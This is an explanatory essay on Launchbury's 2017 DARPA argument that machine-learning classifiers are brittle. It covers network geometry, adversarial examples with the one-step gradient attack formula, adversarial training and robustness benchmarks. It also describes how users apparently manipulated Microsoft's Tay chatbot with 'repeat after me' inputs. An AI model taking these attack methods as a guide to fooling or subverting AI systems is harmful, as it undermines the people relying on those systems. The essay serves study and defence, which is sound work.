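# John Launchbury's argument that statistical machine learning is brittle

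## What Launchbury claimed in 2017

In early 2017 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the military, released a video talk about artificial intelligence by John Launchbury, who ran the agency's computing office. He spoke mainly about the programs that had come to dominate AI over the preceding years, which learn statistical patterns from large collections of examples instead of following rules written by a person. Launchbury thought these programs were powerful but untrustworthy in one way, because they do well on average and then fail on a single case that any person would find easy. He called them "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable". Engineers often call such systems brittle.

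The video was out by 22 February 2017, when the Lifeboat Foundation reposted DARPA's announcement as *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Technica Curiosa has the full text under the same title, with Launchbury's byline.

Before working on AI, Launchbury was a professor at the Oregon Graduate Institute, where he worked on programming languages, particularly Haskell. In 1999 he founded Galois, a company that uses formal methods to prove mathematically that programs do what their specifications require. He joined DARPA in 2014 and became director of its Information Innovation Office in September 2015.

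A formal proof that a program is correct covers every possible input. For a program that sorts a list, the proof shows that the output always holds the same items as the input, in sorted order. A single counterexample, however rare, means that the program is incorrect. Someone trained in such proofs is unlikely to be reassured by an accuracy percentage. In the abstract of his conference talk *Keynote Presentation*, Launchbury (2017) asked how anyone could verify a face recognition system when "it is not clear even how to state a correctness property". Engineers train such systems on examples because nobody has a formula over pixel values that picks out the photographs of a given person, and without one there is no definite property to prove.

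### Four abilities and three waves

Launchbury splits intelligence into four abilities: perceiving, learning, abstracting and reasoning. Arati Prabhakar, DARPA's director until shortly before the video came out, used the same four in her slides, *Powerful But Limited*. She describes perceiving as taking in "rich, complex and subtle information" and reasoning as planning and deciding. Abstracting is the vaguest of the four. Prabhakar uses it to mean creating new meanings, while Launchbury mostly means carrying knowledge from one level or domain to another.

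He then divides AI into three waves. In the first, experts write down what they know as rules, and a computer works out the consequences. His example is TurboTax, the American tax-return program, for which lawyers and accountants turned the tax code into rules. Such a program reasons well about one person's taxes, but it cannot learn, and it cannot perceive anything beyond the form it receives. Launchbury does not think these limits make the first wave obsolete. He points to DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest in which systems built on first-wave techniques found vulnerabilities in computer code.

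The second wave is statistical learning, and Launchbury's case for it rests on two car races. DARPA invited teams to send driverless cars across about 150 miles of desert in California and Nevada (Prabhakar's slides give 140). In 2004 no car finished, and none got further than eight miles. Launchbury blames the vision software, which could not tell whether a dark shape ahead was a shadow or a rock. Prabhakar adds that the cars followed their GPS waypoints very accurately, which narrows the fault to perception. In 2005 five cars finished. Launchbury says the big change was that teams had started to use machine learning and to handle information as probabilities. The comparison does not isolate the effect of machine learning, since the teams had also had another year to fix everything else on their cars, and neither Launchbury nor Prabhakar reports a run with the learning component switched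 off. Still, the 2004 cars had failed specifically at perception, and going from no finishers to five is decent evidence that learning from data fixed that problem.

The typical second-wave program is a classifier, which assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph. In her TED talk *How we're teaching computers to understand pictures*, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li explains why her field stopped writing such programs by hand. She says researchers first described a cat to the computer as a round face, a chubby body, two pointed ears and a long tail. But they had to add to the description for a cat that was curled up or partly hidden, and there was no end to such cases. Li and her colleagues instead collected examples in a database called ImageNet, which held 15 million images in 22,000 categories, including more than 62,000 images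 of cats.

Training repeats the same steps on one example image after another. The classifier starts as a long chain of calculations whose adjustable numbers, the parameters, are random. It takes in an image and produces a score for each class, and at first the top score is usually for the wrong class. The training procedure compares the scores with the correct label and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have raised the correct class's score. Launchbury speaks of 50,000 or 100,000 repetitions, and Li's typical network had 140 million parameters to adjust. Launchbury also gives a geometric account of why this works, in which the network pulls apart tangled clumps of data called manifolds. Nobody writes down what a cat is at any stage. The finished classifier returns whichever class scored highest.

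Launchbury says second-wave systems can perceive and learn but are weak at reasoning and no better than the first wave at abstracting. The third wave, which he calls "contextual adaptation", is mostly a hope. Its systems would build models that explain the things they deal with, and could then give reasons for their answers. In his handwriting example, a second-wave system needs tens of thousands of samples to read digits well. A system with a model of how the hand moves to form a 4 or a 9 might need only one or two, because it could infer which movement produced the mark.

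### What an average leaves out

The central claim comes after the praise. Second-wave systems, Launchbury says, do tremendously well time after time and then produce something bizarre. To see why the first half of that sentence is no protection against the second, it helps to look at what an accuracy figure is. Suppose a classifier *f* labels *N* test images, and write *xᵢ* for the *i*-th image and *yᵢ* for its true label. Then

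accuracy = (1/*N*) × Σ [*f*(*xᵢ*) = *yᵢ*]

where the square bracket counts 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. Adding up the ones and zeros destroys the information about which images contributed the zeros. A system that is 99% accurate on a million images makes 10,000 errors, and the figure of 99% is the same wherever those errors fall.

Where a classifier's errors fall can matter more than how many it makes. Suppose two classifiers each label a million photographs with 99% accuracy, so that each makes 10,000 errors. If the first one's errors all lie among 20,000 badly lit photographs, its owner can send those to a person and rely on the machine for the other 980,000. If the second one's errors are scattered over pictures that look ordinary, its owner would need someone to check the whole million. The chance of a mistake also grows when a system has to make many decisions in a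 row. If each decision is right with probability 0.99 and the errors are independent, the chance of getting through a hundred of them without a mistake is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37%.

Launchbury does not do this arithmetic, give a failure rate for any system, or compare machine error rates with human ones. The comparison matters because people make mistakes too, and if "individually unreliable" meant only "sometimes wrong", it would apply to every human expert. He does add that the machine's mistakes are strange, and says of his first example that no human being would ever say such a thing. He leaves the practical consequence unstated, which is that people have a fair idea of when other people go wrong (in poor light, say, or at the end of a long shift) and can plan around it, but have no such feel for a machine that fails on an easy case. Launchbury argues from examples, though,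 and one would have to measure machine errors to find out whether they really are that unpredictable.

### Three different failures

Launchbury gives three examples and concludes from all three that AI has to move beyond the second wave. The examples have quite different causes.

The first is an ordinary photograph with an absurd caption. *Seeing More Clearly*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a baby in denim overalls staring at the toothbrush in his hand. A program by Andrej Karpathy and Li at Stanford captioned the picture "A young boy is holding a baseball bat." Karpathy and Li (2014), in *Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions*, joined two networks. One turns the image into a list of numbers. The other writes the sentence a word at a time, and at each step gives every word in its vocabulary a probability based on the words so far. Each step is thus a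 classification, with words as the classes. The image enters the calculation directly only at the first step. After that, it can affect the choice of words only through the network's running memory, and phrases common in the training captions also affect that choice.

Karpathy and Li got their best captions when the program kept the seven most promising partial sentences at each step, but 60% of the captions produced that way appeared word for word in the training data. When the program kept only one candidate, the share fell to 25%, but the captions got worse. This reuse may explain why a picture of a small boy holding a stick-shaped object got a stock sentence about baseball, though nobody seems to have traced that error. Li's own explanation, a passing joke in her TED talk, was that a computer that hasn't seen a toothbrush confuses it with a bat. If she was right, the error came from a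 gap in the training data, and more data might have fixed it.

The caption is also a weak illustration of a program that succeeds "again and again and again". It shows the "individually unreliable" half of the slogan well enough, but caption-writing in 2015 was not very impressive statistically. Communications of the ACM reported on a captioning contest held that year, in which judges had to guess whether a person or a machine had written each caption. They attributed about 32% of the leading program's captions to people, compared with 68% of the captions that people had written. The impressive averages of the time came from a narrower task, naming the object in a picture, where error rates had dropped from about 26% to 5 or 6% in five years.

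Launchbury's second example is a photograph of a panda that a vision system labelled a gibbon with 99% certainty after an engineer added a calculated distortion invisible to people. This is evidence that an opponent can choose where a system fails, which is alarming in a military setting. It does not show how often systems mislabel ordinary pictures, because a camera would not produce such a distortion by accident.

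The third is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016 to talk with the public. Users bombarded it with offensive messages, it began to produce its own, and Microsoft took it down after about a day. Launchbury's diagnosis is that "skewed training data creates maladaptation", meaning that a system that keeps learning after its release will learn from whoever uses it. Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised within days for "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets", as Vanian reported in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016). Lee took responsibility for not foreseeing the attack but, according to PCWorld, did not explain how it worked. Many people suspected that users had typed "repeat after me" followed by something vile, and that Tay both repeated the phrase and added it to its vocabulary. Only the addition to its vocabulary would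 be a case of corrupted training data, since repeating the phrase is the result of an ordinary design mistake, and a first-wave chatbot with the same feature would have repeated it too.

The three examples therefore don't support Launchbury's argument equally well. Better data might have prevented the caption error, and tighter control over what users could send the chatbot might have prevented Tay's failure. To show that the whole second wave has a built-in limit, Launchbury needs failures that persist when the data are good and nobody is interfering. Only the caption might qualify, and it came from an early program in a young field.

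### The same argument from DARPA's director

Prabhakar had made the same point with the same picture in a talk at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, on 2 May 2016 (GCN, 2016). According to Breaking Defense's *Jammers, Not Terminators* (2016), she first showed a caption that the software had got right, for a construction worker in an orange vest at the side of a road, and then the baby with the toothbrush. Both captions are among the sixteen samples on Karpathy and Li's (2015) project page, so the same program produced them.

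Prabhakar's wording was sharper than Launchbury's, and she compared the systems with people, which he did not. C4ISRNET's *DARPA works to ensure man can trust machine* quotes her as saying that the best systems are "statistically better than humans at identifying images", but that when they are wrong they are "wrong in ways that no human would ever be wrong". Like Launchbury, she gave no figures in that passage. Steven Walker, who followed her as acting director, said in 2017 that a neural network is right 90% of the time, and that in the last 10% "sometimes it really screws up". He seems to have meant 90% as a round figure, not a measurement.

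Reporters who covered these talks used deadlier examples than the toothbrush. C4ISRNET described software that mistakes a rake for an AK-47 in a drone feed. Breaking Defense described an armed robot that mistakes a civilian's broom for a rifle, but added that experienced human soldiers have made the same kind of mistake. That is awkward for Prabhakar's case, because it shows that machine errors can be lethal without being unlike human ones. Errors that are unlike human ones may also be harmless, as the baseball bat was. Her warning about "where and how we would use this generation of artificial intelligence" depends only on whether the errors are lethal.

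DARPA continued to use the scheme of waves. David Gunning, who worked in Launchbury's office, used the same four abilities and three waves in his slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research at DARPA*. Years later, in *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*, DARPA still described its aim as getting "beyond second-wave machine learning techniques", with more than 30 programmes under way.

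## How a neural network separates data

Launchbury explains the success of second-wave systems geometrically, by treating every image as a point in space. A computer stores a greyscale image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, so a handwritten digit 28 pixels wide and 28 pixels high is a list of 784 numbers. Just as two numbers give a position on a map, 784 numbers give a position in a space of 784 dimensions. Nobody can visualise such a space, but distance works there much as it does on a map, so two images that differ slightly in a few pixels are close together.

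Most of this space contains nothing anyone would recognise. A person who set each pixel's brightness at random would get something like television static, and could repeat this for a lifetime without producing a digit. Recognisable pictures also change gradually into one another. As an object slides across the frame, grows larger or gets darker, the point representing its picture moves along a continuous curve. Mathematicians call curves, surfaces and their higher-dimensional analogues manifolds. The manifold hypothesis is the claim that natural data lies only on low-dimensional manifolds within the space of all possible inputs.

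According to General Dynamics Mission Systems, which bought the small company Deep Learning Analytics in 2019, Launchbury's office at DARPA incorporated the company's work on image manifolds into the 2017 talk. That work included "look angle loops". If a camera circles a vehicle, each picture differs slightly from the one before, and a full turn brings the camera back to the first picture, so the points representing the pictures form a closed loop.

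In the Technica Curiosa text, Launchbury describes a manifold as a structure in which data is "clumped together" inside a much larger space, with a different clump for each kind of thing. This conflates the manifold hypothesis, which is about how thin the clumps are, with a classifier's need for the clumps of different classes not to overlap.

### Stretching and squashing

A neural network moves the points around in a series of steps, called layers. One layer computes

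*h* = *f*(*Wx* + *b*)

where *x* is the list of numbers coming in and *h* the list going out. Multiplying by *W*, a table of adjustable weights, rotates, stretches and squashes the space. Adding *b*, a list of adjustable constants, shifts it. The function *f*, the activation, then bends it by changing each number separately. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and can be written max(0, *z*). An older one is tanh, an S-shaped curve that squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. Each number in *h* is the output of one unit, and the number of units is the layer's width.

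Launchbury calls such networks "spreadsheets on steroids". The comparison is fair because each unit is like a cell whose formula refers to the cells in the previous column. He says there are about twenty columns. The last layer can only separate the classes with a flat cut, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three, so the earlier layers have to move the data until a flat cut works. Launchbury illustrates this with a blue and a red spiral wound around each other. No straight line separates them at first, but stretching and squashing the plane pulls them apart.

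Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, used the same illustration three years earlier in the essay *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014). There, a network with four hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) untangles two spirals, and Olah writes that each layer "stretches and squishes space". Launchbury's text credits nobody for the spirals, so the close resemblance doesn't establish that they came from Olah.

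### An example on a line

The idea is easiest to check with one-dimensional data. Suppose class A consists of the numbers between −1 and 1, and class B of the numbers at a distance of 2 to 3 from zero. No single cut separates them, because A has B on both sides. But a layer with two units can rearrange them. One unit computes max(0, *x* − 1) and the other computes max(0, −*x* − 1). The network adds the two results and classifies the number as B if the sum is above 0.5.

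| *x* | max(0, *x* − 1) | max(0, −*x* − 1) | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | B |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | B |
| 1.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | B |
| 1000 | 999 | 0 | 999 | B |

The sum is 0 everywhere on A and at least 1 everywhere on B, so the network classifies both perfectly. If the two outputs are plotted as coordinates on a plane, the layer moves all of A to the origin and the two halves of B onto the two axes. A straight line across the corner now separates A from B. Olah's essay has nearly the same example, also with two units.

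Training would find such numbers by making many small corrections, as Launchbury describes. Suppose the two units are already right and only the threshold is wrong, at 1.3. The example *x* = 2.1 belongs to B, but its sum is 1.1, so the network outputs A. The training procedure then lowers the threshold slightly, say to 1.25, and tries another example. Once the threshold has fallen to about 1, the network classifies every example correctly and the corrections stop.

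The last two rows of the table show how the network handles inputs unlike its training data, which the picture leaves out. The training data has nothing at 1.6, which lies in the gap between the classes, but the network still classifies it. With a threshold of 0.5 it answers B, and with the threshold of about 1 from the training run it answers A. Both versions classify every example correctly, so the data gives no reason to prefer either. At 1000 both versions answer B, and the sum is far larger than for any real member of B. A program that used a large sum as a sign of certainty would therefore assign its highest certainty to a number unlike anything in its training data.

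Launchbury uses the geometry only to explain why these systems succeed, but it is also relevant to why they fail. The two-unit network did not need the data to form thin clumps, since A and B each fill a whole stretch of the line. Thinness does affect how much of the space lies outside the data. The gaps between classes on the line are short, but if natural images fill only thin structures in hundreds or thousands of dimensions, nearly all of that space contains no natural images, and a classifier will still give an answer for any point there.

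### Do trained networks simplify their data?

In *Topology of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim looked for the untangling directly, inspired by Olah's essay. After each layer, they counted how many separate pieces each class formed and how many holes it had. Most of their data was artificial, so they knew its shape in advance. In one set, nine discs filled the holes of a larger disc, and in another, nine pairs of solid rings interlocked like links in a chain. They kept only networks that made no mistakes on the training data and got about 0.01% of new points wrong.

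In these networks each class nearly always ended up as one piece without holes. Most of the simplification happened in the later layers, and it was faster with ReLU than with tanh. Naitzat and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that tanh always keeps different points apart, while ReLU can collapse a complicated region into a single point, as it did with class A on the line. A network that classifies almost perfectly has to separate its classes somehow, so the gradual simplification is better evidence for Launchbury's picture than the end state is.

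The evidence from real data is thinner. Naitzat and colleagues used four real data sets, including images of handwritten digits, which they first reduced from 784 numbers each to 50. For images of the digit zero, the count of pieces and holes fell from 525 to 1 by the sixth layer of a ReLU network, but was still 9 after ten layers of a tanh network. These counts depend on how close two points must be to be treated as joined. At a coarser setting, the count for the same images started at 6, and at the coarsest it started at 1, so there was nothing to simplify. Naitzat and colleagues think that working out the shape of the set of all cat photographs is far beyond anyone's abilities for the foreseeable future.

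### Interlocked rings

Some networks cannot separate certain shapes. Olah's essay gives the example of a disc surrounded by a ring in the plane. He shows that a network whose layers have only two units can never fully separate the two, however many layers it has, although the one he trained still classified about 80% of the points correctly. Adding a third unit made the problem trivial.

In *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, Ren and Lim (2026) extend this to two interlocked rings in three dimensions. They prove that a plain network of any depth cannot separate the rings if no layer has more than three units, the activation is continuous and never changes direction (ReLU and tanh, for example, never fall), and the final cut is flat.

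The proof uses the linking number, which counts how many times one closed curve winds through another. It is 1 for the interlocked rings, up to a sign. After a successful flat cut it has to be 0, because each ring could then shrink to a point on its own side without touching the other. So some step in the network must change the number, and Ren and Lim rule out each candidate:

- Rotating, stretching, mirroring or shifting the space leaves the rings linked.
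- Flattening the space makes the rings run into each other. Once two points from different classes have landed in the same place, no later layer can tell them apart.
- An activation that only rises keeps points in order along each axis. The rings can therefore slide from their old positions to their new ones without passing through each other, and they stay linked. One that only falls adds a mirror reflection, which does not unlink them either.

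A hidden layer with one more unit than the data has dimensions is enough to remove the obstacle. Naitzat and colleagues trained networks on three-dimensional data of interlocked rings, using at least 15 units in each hidden layer, so the theorem does not apply to those networks.

A narrow network can also escape by folding the space. A residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, makes this possible with ReLU, because

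|*x*| = *x* + 2 max(0, −*x*)

On the line from the earlier example, this folds the negative half onto the positive half. Class A then lies between 0 and 1 and class B between 2 and 3, so a single cut at 1.5 separates them. Attention, the operation by which chatbots' networks combine information from different parts of a text, can produce a rough version of the same V shape. Activations such as GELU, which dips before it rises, can too. Since today's large networks routinely use one or more of these features, the theorem rules out very few of the systems that people rely on.

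Ren and Lim also trained networks with three units per layer on points from two thickened rings, with 30 random starts at each depth. No plain ReLU network got more than 92.8% right, which is still a high score for a network that provably cannot do the task. With residual connections, the best run at each depth from three to eight layers reached 100%. In a similar test with linked spheres in five dimensions, the best plain ReLU network reached 98.6%. Ren and Lim explain that a network can score well there by being wrong only in the small region where the shapes are entangled.

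This is a geometric version of Launchbury's complaint, and Olah had anticipated it. He expected a network that cannot untangle two classes to stretch the tangled part very thin, which gives good accuracy but leaves places where a tiny change in the input flips the answer. He connected this with the slightly altered images that fool image classifiers. Tangled classes are only one possible cause of this sensitivity, though, and nobody has shown that they are the main cause in photographs.

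The lay summary of *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* goes further than the theorem, omitting the limit on width and describing the tangles as "hiding in real photos". The full paper is more careful. Ren and Lim reduced small photographs from 3,072 numbers each to three dimensions before looking for links, which could create links absent from the original data. On deer and dogs, which usually appeared linked, the best network with a folding activation was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the best one without. On frogs and ships, which seldom appeared linked, the gap was 0.1 points. Ren and Lim call this suggestive, which seems right.

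### Curves inside the network

In 2025 Olah wrote that, after a decade of trying to understand what happens inside neural networks, he had found little use for topology, the study of shape without regard to distance. He had found more use in the idea that a network represents each concept as a direction in the space of its internal numbers, and in tracing how these concepts connect into circuits.

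Researchers have nevertheless found curved shapes inside networks. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, by Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, collects many examples from recent research. In language models, days of the week and months of the year form loops, and the years of history lie along a smooth curve. These shapes support Launchbury's picture only indirectly, because they occur in a network's internal numbers, while the manifold hypothesis concerns the raw data. They also do not refute Olah, since Goodfire grants that directions work surprisingly well for many purposes.

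Goodfire's researchers tested whether such a curve affects the network's predictions. They trained a small model to predict the next picture of a simulated car in a valley. Inside the model, the car's possible positions lay along a curve. When the researchers changed the model's internal numbers to move along the curve, the car in the predicted picture moved smoothly over the hills. When they moved in a straight line between two points on the curve, they left the curve, and the picture became garbled. Some of these lines crossed the curve at another point, and there the car jumped to the wrong place on the hill.

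## Misread images and attempts to prevent them

Launchbury's second example, a panda mislabelled as a gibbon, comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), a paper by the Google researchers Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. They gave a photograph of a panda to GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, which labelled it a panda with 57.7% confidence. After they changed the pixels very slightly, the same network labelled the image a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

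An input that someone has altered in this way is an adversarial example. The recipe for the panda fits on one line:

*x*′ = *x* + ε sign(∇ₓ*J*(θ, *x*, *y*))

Here *x* is the picture, *y* its correct label and θ the network's parameters. *J* is the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low score. The gradient ∇ₓ*J* lists, for each number in the picture, how fast the loss would rise if that number went up. Taking the sign keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and ε sets the size of the step. Training also uses a gradient, but it adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, whereas the attack keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the picture to raise it.

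For the panda, ε was 0.007, about the smallest difference in brightness that an ordinary image file can record. The added pattern looks like static. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave GoogLeNet the pattern by itself, the network classified it as "nematode", a kind of worm, with 8.2% confidence, so the pattern did not contain a faint gibbon. The method makes a picture's correct label less likely but does not aim for a particular wrong label, such as "gibbon".

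### Many small pushes

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples, known since 2013, arise because neural networks are too linear. Some researchers had suspected that the networks were too nonlinear, with wildly irregular boundaries between classes. A linear classifier computes its score by multiplying each input number by a weight and adding up the results. An attacker who may change each number by at most ε can raise the score most by increasing every number with a positive weight and decreasing every number with a negative one. With *n* numbers and weights of average size *m*, the score then rises by ε × *m* × *n*. The effect on the score therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the change to each pixel stays tiny.

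A colour picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high consists of 150,528 numbers. If every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 0.007, the aligned change moves the score by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.007, or about 10.5. If each number instead changes up or down at random, most of the effects cancel, and the total typically grows only with the square root of the number of inputs, giving about 388 × 0.01 × 0.007, or 0.03. In a classifier whose score is the logarithm of the odds, adding 10.5 multiplies the odds by about 36,000, while adding 0.03 changes them by 3%. This is why a network can tolerate a camera's random noise and still misclassify an image altered by a calculated pattern that is no stronger.

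Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues point out that engineers choose activations such as ReLU partly because nearly linear networks are easier to train. They tested the idea on handwritten digits with a much larger ε of 0.25, which still leaves the digits legible. A neural network misread 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A classifier with no hidden layers misread 99.9%, so depth does not create the weakness.

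Later evidence supports the idea that the number of inputs matters. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank the same photographs to several sizes and attacked various networks at each size. Attacks needed less distortion as the pictures got larger. They leave open whether this comes from the geometry of high-dimensional data or from the way people build networks.

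### Off the manifold and on it

Launchbury's geometric picture suggests a different explanation from the linear argument, which doesn't involve manifolds. An attacker may be moving an image off the manifold of natural images into the surrounding space, where training does little to determine the network's answers.

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) give the clearest version of this view in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. Natural images can be pictured as a flat sheet floating in the middle of a room, with cats on some parts of the sheet and guacamole on others. When the researchers trained small networks on artificial data of this kind, the boundary between the classes lay almost flat against the sheet, with shallow dimples that took it just below one class and just above the other. One might have expected a vertical wall cutting through the sheet.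 With the boundary this close, a cat picture has to move only a tiny distance straight down to reach the guacamole side. That would explain why the changes are so small and look like static rather than guacamole.

Checking where adversarial examples lie relative to the data manifold requires data whose manifold is known. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) made such data by shifting, stretching, slanting and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. For each adversarial example, they searched for the nearest picture that this process could have produced. It was almost always the original picture, so the attack had moved the picture off the manifold nearly at a right angle. A rougher estimate on handwritten characters gave the same result.

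But Stutz and colleagues also found failures on the manifold. Instead of altering pixels, they altered the letter's position, slant, size and rotation, and looked for settings at which the network misread it. Such settings were harder to find than misleading pixel changes. For handwriting, they had to approximate the manifold with a trained image generator, and one change that caused a misreading removed the tail of an 8. Somebody might really produce pictures like these. The failures are also ordinary test errors. Networks trained on more examples made fewer of them, but were no harder to fool by altering pixels.

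For Launchbury's argument, on-manifold failures are better evidence than off-manifold ones that a system is unreliable in normal use, because they can occur without an attacker. But more data reduces them, so they are weaker evidence of a built-in limit.

Researchers still dispute how much of the weakness lies on the manifold. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) compared two attacks that could make changes of the same total size. They limited one to the 500 directions in which the training pictures vary most, and the other to the 500 in which they vary least. The first cut an ordinary network's accuracy to 12%, and the second cut it to 22%. However, 500 straight directions only loosely approximate a thin, curved manifold, so the first attack could still leave it.

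### What a network accepts as a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of inputs that it assigns to the class with more than 90% confidence. To sample the manifold for "cat", they start from random static and adjust the pixels step by step to raise the network's confidence in "cat", stopping once it passes 90%. With an ordinary network, the result still looks like static to a person.

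Many such runs produce a cloud of points, and Salvatore and colleagues measure how many directions it spreads in with the participation ratio,

*d* = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

where λⱼ is the variance of the cloud along the *j*-th of a set of perpendicular directions. A cloud that varies equally in five directions and not at all in the others gets 5² / 5, or 5. If nearly all the variation is in one direction, the result is close to 1.

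Salvatore and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. Real photographs of one class had about 10 effective dimensions by the participation ratio and about 20 by another measure, which uses the distances between neighbouring points. For an ordinary network's perceptual manifold, the participation ratio was about 3,060. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the inputs the network confidently classifies as cats span nearly the whole space, so any photograph of a dog is close to one of them.

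If they are right, networks that resist attacks better should have perceptual manifolds of lower dimension. This held across 18 networks, although even the most robust had a participation ratio of about 250. In one of the most robust networks, the samples for horse, dog and deer had participation ratios between 80 and 140 and had begun to look like the animals.

This evidence is correlational. Training a network to resist attacks changes many things about it at once, and Salvatore and colleagues did not test whether lowering the dimension alone makes a network more robust.

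The figures of 3,060 and 250 must describe how widely the sampled points are spread, because the perceptual manifold itself has 3,072 dimensions however robust the network is. A classifier's confidence changes continuously with its input, so if it is 95% confident about one picture, it is more than 90% confident about every picture within some small distance in any direction. The manifold therefore contains a small solid ball around each of its points, and a set that contains a solid ball in a space of 3,072 dimensions has 3,072 dimensions itself.

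That spread depends partly on where the sampling starts. Random static varies about equally in all 3,072 directions. If a network is easy to fool, a small change to the static raises the network's confidence past 90%, and the finished samples keep nearly all of the static's spread. A high figure may then be partly another measure of how easy the network is to fool, rather than an explanation of it. One of the paper's own controls supports this reading. In CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits a picture, the participation ratio was above 135,000 out of 150,528 for "a photo of a bedroom" and about the same for a string of gibberish letters.

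In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) show that a network which stores more concepts than it has dimensions must let them overlap. Changing one concept then also changes others, and an attacker can combine these side effects. They found that overlap is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable, and they present their account as a complement to other explanations.

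### Training on attacks

The most successful defence does not depend on settling the cause. In adversarial training, the engineer attacks the network throughout its training and teaches it the correct label for each altered picture. As a formula, the aim is

min over *w* of Σ [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of *L*(*f*(*x* + δ; *w*), *y*) ]

where *w* stands for the network's weights, *L* for the loss, and the sum runs over the training pictures. The inner part looks for the change δ, with no pixel value moving by more than ε, that hurts the current network most. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the pictures changed in this way. Both parts then repeat, because an attack on yesterday's weights may not work on today's. The inner search is also what makes the method expensive: Stutz and colleagues ran up to 40 steps of it for each batch of pictures.

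Goodfellow and colleagues had tried a version that needed less computation, training the network on digits altered by their one-step attack. Its error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and its error rate on ordinary digits also fell slightly. When they trained with random noise of the same strength instead, the network still misread between 86% and 91% of the altered digits, as expected if random changes mostly cancel out. When the adversarially trained network failed, its confidence still averaged 81.4%.

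Testing a defence with the attack it trained on tends to overstate how well it works, and researchers broke many early defences by designing new attacks for them. The usual measure now is robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network gets right under any change an attacker makes within a stated limit. For CIFAR-10 the usual limit is 8/255 for each colour value, or about 3% of the range from darkest to brightest. Testers can't try every permitted change, so they run AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks, and count a picture as safe if all four fail. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might succeed where these four failed.

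The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues examined has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%. It classifies nearly every test photograph correctly, but an attacker can make it fail on any of them. This fits Launchbury's description, "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable", very well, provided that an attacker is present.

The best defended network does far better. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 robust networks from the public leaderboard RobustBench, reports a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% for this network. The record dates from 2024, and Bunzel noted in July 2026 that the leaderboard had no newer model. An attacker can still defeat this network on a quarter of the pictures, in a task with only ten classes. On ImageNet, which has larger pictures and 1,000 classes, the best robust accuracy Bunzel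 reports is 62.12%, with the attacker limited to changes half as large.

The protection also covers only a narrow range of attacks. Xiao and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network that kept 50.2% accuracy under an ordinary attack, which changes pixels within a set limit. When they used an image generator to vary the picture's content instead, accuracy fell to 8.5%. The two attacks are not equally strong, because the generated pictures could exceed the pixel limit. But a real attacker would have no reason to stay within it.

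### The cost in clean accuracy

The difference of about one percentage point between 94.78% and 93.6% is a misleading measure of how much clean accuracy a robust network loses, because the two networks have different designs and the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier reaches 99.5%. Bunzel therefore compared each robust network with an ordinary one of the same architecture, or a closely related one if nobody had published a figure for the exact architecture. The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points.

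| Test set and limit | Loss, all matches | Loss, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Its exact-match figure is based on only ten networks, and the record holder on CIFAR-10 has no exact match. The averages also include years of older work, and the ordinary networks' scores come from published sources with different training recipes, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of adversarial training.

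Researchers disagree about whether the loss of accuracy is inevitable. In the model that Shamir and colleagues propose, adversarial training deepens the dimples in the boundary, which must then turn more sharply between neighbouring classes and may miss small groups of pictures altogether. Stutz and colleagues argue that a network can be both robust and accurate if it has enough training data. Leaderboard results so far lean towards the view that the loss is inevitable, though more for some tasks than for others. One robust ImageNet network scored 0.39 points above its ordinary counterpart.

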